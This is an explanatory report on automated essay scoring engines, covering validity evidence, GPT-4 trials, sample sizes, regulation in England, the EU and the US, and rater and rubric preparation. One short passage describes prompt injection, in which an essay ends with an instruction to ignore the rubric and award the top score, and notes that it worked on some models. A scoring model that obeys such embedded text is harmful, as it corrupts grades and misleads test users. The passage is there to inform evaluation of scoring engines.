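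Wilkens and colleagues' study is more thorough than most. They note that NLP researchers usually test engines on the same public essays with a single measure of agreement, and that a 2023 review found most studies covered only a few of the five areas. This supports the complaint Madnani and Cahill made about their field eight years earlier.

Williamson and colleagues' 2012 framework gives specific guidelines for engines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, where a second score from a person can reveal some of an engine's mistakes. That limit on the guidelines matters more now than it did in 2012. By 2025, an engine alone scored about 90 per cent of student essays in New Jersey. Without a person's score to check most essays, the state would need stronger evidence than the guidelines call for.

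### What a generative engine adds to the list

The five areas apply to every engine, but the evidence needed in each depends on how the engine works. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) compares the evidence developers need for human raters, feature-based engines and generative engines. The following table gives the main differences.

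| What developers must show | Human raters | Feature-based engine | Generative engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| That scoring follows the rubric | Training materials, sample answers and a qualifying test that match the construct | A link between the features and the rubric, and an expert review of features and weights | Reasons for choosing the model, and a record of the instructions, examples and any extra training |
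| That scores are consistent | Agreement between raters, and checks of their accuracy | Agreement with human ratings, before launch and during use | The same agreement, plus studies that score the same answers repeatedly over time |
| That scores have good reasons | Raters think aloud as they apply the rubric | Expert notes on answers at every score level | Expert notes, plus an expert review of the model's explanations |
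| That scores are fair | Agreement between raters within each group | Human and engine scores compared by group, and a check that features work alike across groups | The same comparison by group, plus a report on the model's training data and on published fairness results |

The generative column is the longest mainly because generative engines have a weaker connection to human scoring. Developers fit a feature-based engine to human ratings. If they can show that the raters followed the rubric and that the engine predicts the ratings well, part of the evidence supporting the raters' scores also supports the engine's. The same is true of neural engines such as those based on BERT, but the quality of the human ratings matters even more because no one can usefully inspect these engines' weights. A general-purpose language model given only a rubric and an essay has not been fitted to those ratings,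 so its developers must establish the connection afterwards by comparing its scores with good human ones.

Repeated scoring is necessary because a generative engine may give the same essay a 4 today and a 3 tomorrow. Operators can reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's output. When Casabianca and colleagues set it to zero, a Llama model with extra training gave perfectly consistent scores, but GPT-4 did not. Suppliers also withdraw old versions of their models, so the university could end up comparing this year's 4 with a 4 from a different engine last year. Casabianca and colleagues recommend scoring the same set of answers in every scoring period, so that any change in the scores comes from the engine.

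Test takers can also try prompt injection on a generative engine, for example by ending an essay with an instruction to ignore the rubric and award the top score. Casabianca and colleagues tried this on several models, and it worked on some of them.

Casabianca and colleagues' main example used answers to 14 writing questions from three ETS tests: the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for future teachers. Trained raters and e-rater had already scored the answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question, rubric and answer, with no scored examples, and asked for a score and feedback.

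| Test | Answers | QWK, GPT-4 and human raters | QWK, e-rater and human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On the GRE and Praxis questions, GPT-4 also pulled scores towards the middle. Its median score was one point higher than the human raters' score when they gave a 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower when they gave a 6. A university that required a 4 and used GPT-4's scores would have admitted many applicants who got a 3 from human raters.

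GPT-4 did better in another comparison, which used 123 TOEFL answers with two human ratings each. Its scores correlated 0.79 with the second rater's, while the two raters' scores correlated 0.70 with each other. Averaging the GPT-4 and e-rater scores raised the correlation to 0.84. On Praxis, however, the same average reached only 0.75, far below the 0.94 between human raters. A company that tested the combination only on TOEFL could have wrongly concluded that it would work as well on Praxis. Casabianca and colleagues caution that a high correlation does not show that the engines' scores had a sound basis.

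Casabianca and colleagues then filled in the list of evidence for GPT-4 and had to leave much of it blank. They had not repeated the scoring at different times, compared the scores with other sections of the tests or checked how GPT-4 handled unusual answers. They also had too few answers to compare groups of test takers. Content experts had reviewed GPT-4's feedback on some of the answers and judged it accurate for 65 per cent of them. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to support using GPT-4's scores in these tests, except in combination with e-rater, human raters or both, and they would have kept e-rater for now.

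The comparison favored e-rater, which developers had trained to predict human scores, while GPT-4 got no scored examples. Later trials that gave GPT-4 examples brought no large improvement. All five researchers worked for ETS, which owns e-rater. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. The list of missing evidence is still useful, because a company that switches to a newer model must supply the same evidence.

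Casabianca and colleagues also leave open whether developers could one day do without human judgements altogether. Some of the evidence in their table, such as repeated scoring or correlations with other tests, does not depend on human scores. But an engine that consistently measured vocabulary instead of writing ability could pass those checks, because the two are related. Someone who understands the rubric would still have to read the essays to detect this.

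### How many test takers make the evidence worthwhile

Casabianca and colleagues warn that an off-the-shelf language model may save less than a company hopes, because expert reviews and repeated studies cost money. The savings depend heavily on the number of test takers, since a company needs almost as much evidence for a small test as for a large one.

Consider one basic figure, the percentage of answers to which the engine and a human rater give exactly the same score. A company expects about 75 per cent and wants to know the true figure to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula for the size of a random sample is

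n₀ = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²,

where p is the expected percentage, e is the margin of error, both as decimals, and 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence. Here this gives 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.03², or about 800 answers. Two people should score each one, so that the company can also compare the engine's agreement with the agreement between human raters. It needs such a sample for every question, since an engine may do well on one and badly on another.

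For a test with 400,000 test takers, 800 answers are 0.2 per cent of the total. For a test with 2,000, the company can use a slightly smaller sample, because each answer it checks leaves noticeably fewer unknown. The finite-population correction allows for this:

n = n₀ ÷ (1 + (n₀ − 1) ÷ N),

where N is the number of test takers. With N = 2,000, the result is about 570 answers, or 29 per cent of them all.

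Suppose the company currently pays one person to score each essay. In the small test, checking the engine takes two human scores for each of 570 essays, or 1,140 ratings, which is more than half of the 2,000 the engine was supposed to save. If the engine also needs 1,500 scored essays for training, the company will need more essays than it has test takers. A generative engine may not need those training essays, but the company would still have to check it. In the large test, the check takes 1,600 ratings out of 400,000.

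Checking groups of test takers separately makes the difference even larger. If 200 of the 2,000 test takers share a first language, the company would need about 160 of their essays, or four in five, to get the same precision for that group.

A small testing programme can reduce the cost in several ways. It could accept a margin of error of 5 points, which requires checking about 250 of the 2,000 essays, but it could not then tell 75 per cent from 71. It could also use the same question for four years. With 8,000 test takers in total, it would need to check about 730 essays, or 9 per cent. But the question might leak, and test takers in the fourth year may write differently from those in the first. A programme that already has two human scores for each essay from earlier years is in the best position. It has already paid for much of the evidence, provided that it keeps using the same questions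 and attracts similar test takers.

The calculations also favour the engine in one respect, because a developer needs other figures besides exact agreement. Casabianca and colleagues had 246 TOEFL answers across five questions. GPT-4 and e-rater gave exactly the same score to half of them, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, and the margin would be wider for any single question.

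### When not to automate

Human scoring also has drawbacks, because results take longer and raters make mistakes. A small programme that cannot afford raters might drop the essay and set only multiple-choice questions, which would cover even less of the construct. Developers should therefore compare the engine with whatever they would use instead. Even so, they should decide against the engine in several situations.

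Machine scoring does not suit a test's purpose when the engine misses part of the rubric that the decision depends on and no human rater will cover that part. The company in the admission example could honestly report a score for language alone, but that score would not be enough if the university needs to know whether applicants can argue.

Developers should also stop if trained human raters cannot agree with one another. Otherwise, they would train the engine on unreliable scores and check it against equally unreliable ones. They need to improve the rubric or the raters' training first, and may find that the test question is causing the disagreement.

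A testing programme that keeps changing its questions may never have time to gather the evidence that machine scoring requires. New Hampshire returned to human scoring in 2024 for a similar reason. If the programme is also small, checking the scoring engine may cost more than the engine saves. A company that skips these checks to save money no longer has evidence for the scores it sells.

The seriousness of the decision also matters. A test taker can ignore a bad score on a practice test. But if she could lose a university place or a visa, and her language group is too small for anyone to check whether the engine scores it fairly, the company has no good basis for letting the engine alone determine her score.

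A company should not use a supplier's model if the supplier can change it in the middle of a testing season and the company has no money to keep checking it. It also should not use the model if the supplier withholds so much information that the company cannot meet Standard 4.19's requirement to explain why the model suits the test. In some places, a regulator may forbid the scoring engine however good the evidence is.

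## Finding out what laws and regulators allow

England's exam regulator forbids letting an engine alone decide a student's mark on a written answer, but Texas does this every year. The European Union's AI Act permits it but will place duties on the engine's maker and on the body that uses it. In the United States, federal officials ask each state for evidence that its school test scores are sound, whether people or machines produced them. Developers need to know these rules before they design the scoring process, because the rules affect how many human raters a test will need.

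### England: an assessor must be a person

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark GCSEs, A levels and vocational qualifications. In September 2023 it told them all in writing that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. It based this mainly on its existing rules. Ofqual's *Section J*, which defines the terms in those rules, describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using criteria to judge a learner's attainment.

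Other rules depend on that definition. For technical qualifications, Ofqual's *Marking and moderation (Conditions TQ9 to TQ10)* requires trained, competent assessors to do all the marking that schools and colleges do not do themselves. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* states that, in colleges that teach its courses, an engine cannot be the assessor because it is not a person, even when the college is responsible for marking.

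Ofqual's policy paper of April 2024 added a precautionary reason, which was that AI might be biased or inaccurate and students might not be able to find out how it arrived at their marks. Better evidence could address this concern, but an engine would still not be a person, so even a developer with excellent results would need Ofqual to change its rules or how it interprets them.

Ofqual does allow computer marking when human experts have set the marking rules and the program cannot go beyond them, and it does not count such a program as AI. Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for Ofqual by a different Williamson from the two mentioned earlier, helps to explain why. If the only correct answer is "oxygen", experts use their judgement when they write the question and decide which misspellings to accept, so little judgement remains for the marking itself.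 With a long essay, the marker exercises much of the judgement while reading.

Feature-based engines are hard to classify under this scheme. Their formula stays fixed during the test, but its weights come from human marks instead of an expert's rule. Joanna Williamson groups these engines with systems people typically call AI, so a developer should not count on the exemption.

### How much human marking is enough?

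Ofqual has not said exactly how much of the marking a person must do. In its 2023 letter, it ruled out AI as a sole marker. Joanna Williamson writes at one point that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the rules, which could exclude many more arrangements. The Texas system would break the rules under either wording, because most answers there get no human score.

Her paper compares five ways of combining AI with human marking:

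| Arrangement | Main observations |
|---|---|
| The engine marks every answer and people check a sample | The awarding organisation must prove that the marks are valid, reliable and unbiased, and experts do not agree on how much evidence is enough. One unexplained wrong mark might mean marking every answer again. |
| The engine marks every answer and a person reviews each mark | This saves no work, and reviewers may simply follow the engine. It would produce useful data for research. |
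| The engine and a person mark separately, and a reviewer examines large differences | The engine's mark cannot influence the person. The awarding organisation must check whether disagreements affect some groups more than others. |
| The engine marks most answers and people mark those it is likely to get wrong | Students may in practice face slightly different criteria, which could be unfair. |
| The engine marks some criteria and a person marks the rest | The two may give credit twice for the same quality. |

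Separate marking fits Ofqual's rules most easily, because a person judges every answer and the engine serves as a check. But it costs more than having one person mark alone, and it is doubtful whether the arrangements that save money are legal.

Adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem. Joanna Williamson cites a legal argument that AI is the real decision-maker if a person approves its output without scrutiny. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a piece of student work that had deliberately been given a wrong mark of five out of ten. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI corrected it less, and their marks were 22 per cent further from the correct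 mark. When it was too generous, the supposed source made no difference. Examiners who mark hundreds of answers to the same question might behave differently, but the result is a good reason to have people mark before they see the engine's score.

### What the working paper says about public trust

Joanna Williamson describes qualifications as part of a social contract in which students agree to sit a standard test on the promise that universities and employers will value the result. She cites Newton, another assessment researcher, who argues that the public tolerates random marking errors better than bias because people accept exams as an alternative to bribery and nepotism. If he is right, a scoring engine that consistently underrates one group could damage trust more than examiners who disagree at random, even if the engine's errors are smaller on average.

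Students also have what she calls legitimate expectations, which can come from long practice as well as explicit promises. At present, they expect an expert who understands their work to mark it. She points to the strong reactions when England changed its grading arrangements during the COVID-19 pandemic, including by using an algorithm. She worries that specialists might find the evidence for a scoring engine convincing while students still could not understand how it marked them or who was responsible, though she does not claim that AI marking would necessarily damage confidence.

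According to the paper, there are principled arguments for using AI marks in high-stakes tests under the right conditions, but no general case for their validity. The paper calls for evidence from each particular qualification, using that qualification's own students and question types. This evidence is hard to collect in England because exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never try them out on students first. Most students also still write by hand, so a program would have to read the handwriting before an engine could mark the answer.

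### The July 2026 update and the industry's reply

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 but did not announce any relaxation of the sole-marker rule. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, published by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, relays Ofqual's statement that its regulatory approach "remains the same". Ofqual's five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. The emphasis has changed, however, and its list of what it will do now starts with safe innovation and growth, followed by keeping its rules proportionate and managing risks. Ofqual also names the business secretary, alongside the education and technology secretaries, among the ministers who requested the paper.

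Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, was more sceptical in a speech prepared for an education festival that summer. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI could cut costs and improve accuracy in the qualifications system, but was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking.

The e-Assessment Association (eAA), whose members include technology companies and awarding organisations, welcomed the update and called for policy to be put into practice faster. It argued that exam boards already use double marking, moderation and statistical checks because human markers get tired and drift from the standard. It therefore wants AI to be judged on whether it makes this whole process more accurate, consistent and fair, without being expected to be perfect. The eAA still regards human oversight as fundamental, and it did not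 ask Ofqual to drop the sole-marker rule.

As evidence, the eAA described a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time, across tens of thousands of answers. People reviewed the answers that the system marked with low confidence. The eAA did not name the project or say what kind of questions it involved, so the figure is weak evidence of how well AI would mark, for example, A-level history essays.

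### Academic judgement in English universities

Ofqual's sole-marker rule applies to the qualifications it regulates, but universities have a different reason for caution. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints, cannot consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. Wonkhe argues that this protection depends on an expert having formed a view of the work. If so, a student could still complain that no expert had done so.

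One MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator gave more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an AI-detection program. A university that officially used AI in marking could not rely on the same defence. It would at least need a record of what the human marker read and decided.

### European Union: permission with duties

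The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. Annex III lists four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an educational institution, or which institution they attend
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or will be able to access
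- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

An engine that scores school exam essays evaluates learning outcomes. One built for a university entrance test would probably also fall under the admission category. Article 6 makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or look for unusual patterns in marking that people have already finished. An engine that produces the marks would almost certainly not qualify, but a program that flags unusually harsh examiners might, if it does not replace or influence the marks without proper human review.

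The provider, usually the company that develops the engine and markets it under its own name, has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the engine's life, check that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, make sure the engine is appropriately accurate, and give users clear instructions. Before launch, the provider assesses whether the engine conforms to the Act, which it can do without an outside inspector for educational systems. It then registers the engine in an EU database and monitors it in use.

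Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A testing company that rents a general-purpose chatbot and turns it into an essay-scoring engine would therefore take on those duties, and would need information from its supplier to comply with the law as well as with professional standards.

The body that uses the engine, such as an exam board or university, is the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent, trained people, monitor the engine, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell students that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the engine. If a decision based on the engine's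 output significantly affects a person, Article 86 gives that person a right to a meaningful explanation of the engine's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the engine so that people can understand its limits, watch for their tendency to trust it too much, and override its output. It does not require a person to mark every answer. An arrangement that breaks Ofqual's rules could therefore comply with the Act, although a member state's own exam laws might prohibit it.

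The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. An engine already on the market by then will come under these duties only if its design changes significantly, but engines intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Since February 2025, schools and universities have not been allowed to use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that scores spoken answers should therefore not add a feature that claims to detect nervousness from a student's voice.

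### United States: evidence about the scores

No federal agency has to approve a scoring engine before a state uses it. The Elementary and Secondary Education Act requires states that accept certain federal school funding to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, and science less often. These tests must be valid, reliable and consistent with nationally recognised professional and technical testing standards.

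States show through peer review that they comply. They send documents to the US Department of Education, outside testing experts examine them, and the department decides whether the evidence meets the requirements. It can ask for more evidence and attach conditions to a state's grant.

*A State's Guide to the U.S. Department of Education's Assessment Peer Review Process*, which the department published in 2018, calls for standard, documented scoring procedures that produce reliable and meaningful results. For human scoring, suitable evidence includes clear rubrics, training and qualifying procedures for raters, and checks of their agreement. For machine scoring, a state can describe how the developer built, calibrated and validated the algorithm and how the state monitors it. The state can also compare machine and human scores, including for students with disabilities and English learners,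 and report audits in which people rescore some answers.

These are examples of evidence, and the guide sets no minimum level of agreement. Human scores remain the standard for comparison, but these rules do not give individual students the right to a human score. Reviewers depend largely on the documents the state submits. Peer review does not cover private admissions tests such as the GRE, whose developers answer mainly to their customers, professional standards and general law.

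Texas law also requires that, before the state gives certain tests, an entity independent of both the Texas Education Agency and the test's developers determine from empirical evidence that the test is valid and reliable. Legislators added this requirement, Section 39.023(a-11) of the Texas Education Code, in 2015. It refers to the assessment instrument and does not mention scoring engines, so people could dispute whether a new way of scoring calls for a new determination.

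In August 2024, five Texas school districts, later joined by others, sued to stop the state from publishing that year's A to F ratings. They argued that the state education agency had not obtained the required independent evidence for the redesigned STAAR test, and they objected to the use of computers to score written answers. A Travis County judge blocked the ratings. In 2025 the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals lifted the block, and the agency published the 2024 and 2025 ratings together that August.

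The districts failed to stop the ratings, but that outcome is not evidence that the engine scored accurately. The legal question was whether a court should restrain the education commissioner, which can be answered without validating the engine. An earlier lawsuit, which delayed the 2023 ratings, was about tougher standards for college and career readiness, not automated scoring.

### A human judgement or sufficient evidence

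Ofqual's rule reflects the view that students are owed a person's judgement. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, argues that a marking system could be technically perfect and still fail if people did not understand it or know who was responsible when something went wrong. Students accept an exam's power over their future partly because they can challenge a result. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* reports that Bauckham told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, and warned that AI would complicate an appeals system built around a second human review. On this view, an exam board would still owe students a person's judgement even if an engine were more accurate, just as a court could not replace its judge with a program merely because the program made fewer mistakes.

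American peer review fits the opposing view, that any scoring method is acceptable if there is enough evidence for its scores. Students most need the right result. Suppose human markers give 10 per cent of students the wrong grade, while an engine would give 6 per cent the wrong grade and treat every group at least as well. A rule requiring human marking would then cause 4,000 more wrong grades for every 100,000 students. A regulator would have to tell those students that having a person read their work was worth the error. The evidence standard also applies to human markers, whose mistakes are easier to overlook because people are used to them.

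Defenders of human judgement sometimes compare a scoring engine with an ideal examiner. Joanna Williamson acknowledges that people cannot fully describe how they reach decisions, and that a second marker is unlikely to check any particular script. She also claims that no current AI exercises academic judgement, but this claim depends on her definition of judgement as a deliberate mental activity directed at another person's thinking, so more accurate marking could never refute it. Whether students are owed this kind of judgement is an ethical question that agreement statistics cannot settle.

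The evidence standard has a practical weakness because someone must decide how much evidence is enough, and neither the federal guide nor the Texas statute gives a number. An independent evaluation matters a great deal when a state chooses the engine, compiles the evidence and benefits from the savings. The Texas districts had reason to insist on one, whether or not they were right to try to block the ratings.

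The disagreement would narrow if an engine had passed an independent evaluation and every student could ask a qualified person to re-mark their answer without seeing the engine's score. This arrangement would preserve much of what Bauckham values in appeals. It still would not satisfy Ofqual's current rules, because students who did not appeal would have no human assessor.

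## Preparing human scores and building the engine with subject-matter experts

Developers train most engines to reproduce human scores, so they need good human scores to train on. According to ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a close match with human scores is by far the most important evidence that an engine measures the construct, and often the only evidence. The match is very weak evidence if the raters scored badly.

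### Training and checking the raters

Raters learn a rubric largely from anchor responses. ETS recommends that several experts agree on each response's score and that the set include different styles and approaches at every score level. Raters who have seen only elegant essays earn a 4 may mark down a blunt essay that argues just as well. Raters also need examples of off-topic and other unusual answers, with instructions on whether to score such answers or pass them to a more experienced rater.

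Experts can also improve agreement by rewriting the rubric. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* gives the example of a rubric line that asks for the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between raters by up to 30 per cent. However, raters may start counting details without checking whether they support the concept.

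A rater who passes the qualifying test may later become stricter or more lenient, which psychometricians call rater drift. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, describe calibration as one way to control it. To show that they still apply the rubric as intended, raters score essays that experts have already scored.

ETS illustrates further checks with an invented admissions test for professional schools. About every twentieth essay that a rater sees is a seeded response, whose score experts have already agreed on. Supervisors also rescore a few of each rater's essays, although this only compares the rater with one other person. Once a year, the programme mixes 2,000 essays from the previous three years into the current ones. If the new scores for essays that originally earned a 3 average above 3.25 or below 2.75, staff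 investigate whether the raters as a group have become more lenient or stricter.

Some essays also need scores from two raters, neither of whom sees the other's score. The invented programme does this for a random 5 per cent. In their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier, Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari recommend at least two independent scores for essays that will train an engine. The average of two scores contains less random error than a single score, and the differences between them show how much trained raters disagree. Developers should keep both original scores, which they will need to correct agreement statistics for rater error.

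A programme needs a rule for resolving scores that are far apart. In the invented test, if the human and engine scores differ by more than one point, the programme obtains another human score and averages all three. The same rule can work for two human raters. If they give an essay 2 and 5 and another rater gives it 3, the result is 3.33. Dropping the 5 would give 2.5, but ETS cautions that dropping the outlying score is not always advisable. Other programmes replace the earlier scores with a senior rater's score.

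Double scoring can be slightly unfair. If a programme double-scores only some students' essays and uses both scores, those students get more reliable results than everyone else. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* notes that a programme can avoid this by double-scoring every response and resolving all disagreements, which costs much more. The invented ETS programme uses its extra scores only to check quality.

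### Choosing essays to train the engine

A simple random sample represents the test takers well but may contain very few of the kinds of essays that are hard for an engine to score. If 2 per cent of essays earn a 6, a random sample of 1,500 will contain about 30 of them. If 4 per cent of test takers speak a particular first language, the sample will contain about 60 of their essays, of which probably only one will have a 6.

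Developers can oversample the rare essays. If they put 150 top-scoring essays in the sample of 1,500, these make up 10 per cent of it instead of 2 per cent. When they estimate the engine's accuracy for all test takers, they should give each of these essays a weight of 0.2 (2 ÷ 10) and each of the others a weight of about 1.09 (98 ÷ 90). Otherwise, the estimate will be for a population with five times the real proportion of excellent writers. ETS notes that oversampling may make scores fairer but somewhat less accurate across all test takers, so developers should discuss this trade-off when they design the sample.

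Developers can find essays with rare scores only by looking at existing scores. If they pick essays because one rater gave them a 6, they will also pick some that deserved a 5 but had a generous rater. They should therefore collect a new independent score for each essay they select and train the engine on the new score.

The conditions in which students wrote the essays also matter. Students may make less effort in a trial because the result does not count, so ETS warns against assuming that findings from a trial will hold in the real test. If the engine is trained on trial essays, few of them may be long and carefully planned.

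### What an engine learns from raters' habits

In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large writing test to study rater habits such as severity, which means scoring too low, and centrality, which means avoiding the ends of the scale. They found that an engine may reproduce these habits when its training scores contain them.

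The harm done by a rater's scoring habit depends on whether it affects essays at random or mainly those of a particular kind. Suppose one rater in ten scores a point too high, and the programme assigns essays at random. The training scores will be 0.1 points too high on average, and so will the engine's. But if that rater scores all the essays on one question, an engine trained on several questions may learn to add a point for words typical of that question.

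A shortcut that all the raters share is harder to detect because they still agree with one another. If they all give half a point too much to any essay with five tidy paragraphs, an engine that counts paragraphs will learn to add the half point too. It will then agree with the raters better than an engine that correctly ignores the number of paragraphs, so a developer who chooses the engine with the highest agreement will choose the one that learned the raters' mistake.

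If raters are judging essays by their number of paragraphs, seeded responses can reveal it, provided the experts who scored those responses did not do the same. Experts can also sort a few hundred essays by number of paragraphs and check whether the scores follow the rubric within each group. They should do this before anyone trains the engine, while the raters can still rescore the essays.

### From rubric to features

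For a feature-based engine, subject-matter experts and researchers should go through the rubric line by line and ask what the program will compute for each part. The English test in the earlier admission example has a rubric that covers argument, organisation and language. The following table matches each of these to features that ETS lists for e-rater.

| What the rubric asks for | Related e-rater features | What the features miss |
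|---|---|---|
| A position with good reasons | Development; coherence, measured by tracking related words through the essay | Whether the reasons are relevant, true or consistent |
| Ideas in a clear order | Organisation, such as a thesis statement, main points, supporting details and a conclusion | Whether this order suits the argument |
| Correct language | Grammar, usage, spelling, capital letters, prepositions, common word combinations and style | Whether an error confuses the reader |
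| A good range of language | Sentence variety, average word length and sophistication of word choice | Whether each word fits its sentence |

The last column matters most for deciding whether to use the engine. An applicant could use many related words about cars and pollution while contradicting herself in every paragraph. Experts can ask researchers to develop another feature, have human raters judge the argument, or limit what the test claims to measure.

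Experts should also review the engine's feature weights. If the rubric gives argument half the credit but the features related to argument barely affect the score, the engine does not follow the rubric. In the invented admissions test, organisation and development carry much more weight than word length and word choice, which fits a task that asks for an argument. The developers also set any negative weight to zero. Without this limit, when features overlap, a formula can predict human scores slightly better by subtracting points for good organisation, which would be hard to defend to a test taker.

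Engines that score knowledge may have a looser connection to the rubric. ETS's other invented programme scores short answers in social studies. Many of its features are sequences of characters or words from the answer, such as "signed in". Others record whether a keyword such as "Declaration of Independence" appears. But the rubric gives points for accurate evidence, and a student can use the keyword while getting the date of the Declaration wrong. As with neural engines, most of the connection to the rubric comes from the human scores.

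### Should an engine reward length?

Madnani and Cahill reject essay length as a feature, even though it predicts human scores well. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found a correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores in ASAP 2.0, a set of essays by American students. The square of 0.71 is about 0.50, so length alone accounts for about half the variance in those scores.

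It is reasonable to think that length measures something useful, because a student who explains three reasons and gives an example of each will usually write more than one who only lists them. ETS includes length "where appropriate" among the features for its invented social studies test, as a measure of detail and elaboration. The ETS document, to which Cahill contributed, is compatible with Madnani and Cahill's position because the social studies test measures knowledge, while they were writing about tests of writing proficiency.

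Students who develop their ideas write more, which explains why good scores may correlate with length. But fast typists and students who repeat themselves also write more, so the correlation does not justify giving points for extra words. Christodoulou and Wheadon add that if an engine rewards long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach students to write that way.

Deleting the length feature may not solve the problem. A count of main points also tends to rise with length, and neural and generative engines can respond to length without having a feature for it. Subject-matter experts can test whether length still affects scores by writing pairs of essays. One pair could make the same argument in 250 and 350 words, and both essays should earn about the same score unless the rubric rewards concision. In a second pair, both essays could be 300 words, but one would develop its reasons and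 the other would repeat them. An engine that measures development should give the first essay a clearly higher score.

Comparisons with human raters are harder to interpret. On ASAP 2.0, scores from the best model in the study by Kucia and colleagues had a correlation of 0.47 with essay length, compared with 0.71 for the human scores. The researchers suggest that the model followed the rubric's content criteria more strictly than the raters did. However, its scores correlated only about 0.6 with the human scores. If the model had simply reproduced the raters' scores with random errors, its correlation with length would have been about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. Its lower correlation with length is therefore not good evidence that it gave length less weight than the raters did.

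The results on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by students learning English, suggest the opposite. The correlation with length was 0.18 for human scores and 0.33 for the model's scores. Random errors would have made the model's correlation lower than the raters', so the model probably gave more credit than the raters did for length, or for something correlated with it.

### Instructions and examples instead of features

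Developers of a generative engine write instructions and supply sample responses instead of choosing features. They may include the experts' notes explaining the scores. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on human-scored responses, but it may then learn the raters' habits along with their scores. A few sample responses can strongly influence the engine's scoring, so experts should choose them as carefully as they choose anchor responses for human raters. Developers must also keep these samples out of the essays they use to check the engine.

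Developers can put the rubric into the model's instructions in several ways. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested five methods on tasks that included argumentative essays. One method gives the model a single rubric, while others give it a list of items to check or break the rubric into separate criteria.

Kucia and colleagues found that giving a model the full rubric did not always help. They tested five open models on three sets of essays, without fine-tuning or sample responses. One version of the instructions gave only the scale and, where there were several criteria, their names. The other added the full description of each score level. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, which performed best overall.

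| Essays | What the model scored | QWK with short instructions | QWK with full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (24,728 essays) | Overall quality | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DREsS (8,487 essays) | Three criteria | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (6,482 essays) | Six criteria | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The full rubric helped with a single holistic score but usually hurt with analytic scores, which rate each criterion separately, with some exceptions among the weaker models. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another, but they did not test this explanation.

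The average for ELLIPSE also combines very different results for individual criteria. With the short instructions, QWK was 0.57 for cohesion, or how well the essay hangs together, but only 0.20 for grammar. The model scored grammar 1.04 points lower than the raters did, on a scale from 1 to 5. One possible reason is that the model was not told the writers were learning English, so it may have held them to the standard of native speakers.

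A developer could correct much of this severity by adding about a point to every grammar score. This would raise QWK for grammar from 0.20 to roughly 0.49, based on the averages and spreads that Kucia and colleagues report. It would not change the order of the essays, so disagreement about which students write more grammatically would remain. Five essays were typically enough to detect a consistent bias on ELLIPSE, but estimating its exact size takes more.

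Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the study did not include commercial models such as GPT-5 or Claude, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. They are still a good reason to compare several versions of the instructions and to check each criterion separately.

### Does the rubric control the score?

A generative engine may report separate scores for grammar, vocabulary and cohesion without judging each one separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for separate judgements inside 25 open base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) with up to about 10 billion parameters. They used 75 human-scored answers from BESTEP, an English test for Taiwanese college students, which has a rubric with six criteria.

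The researchers first checked whether the models' internal calculations contained information about quality. A simple formula applied to those numbers accounted for an average of 77 per cent of the variance in human scores for the longest task, but only 43 per cent for the shortest.

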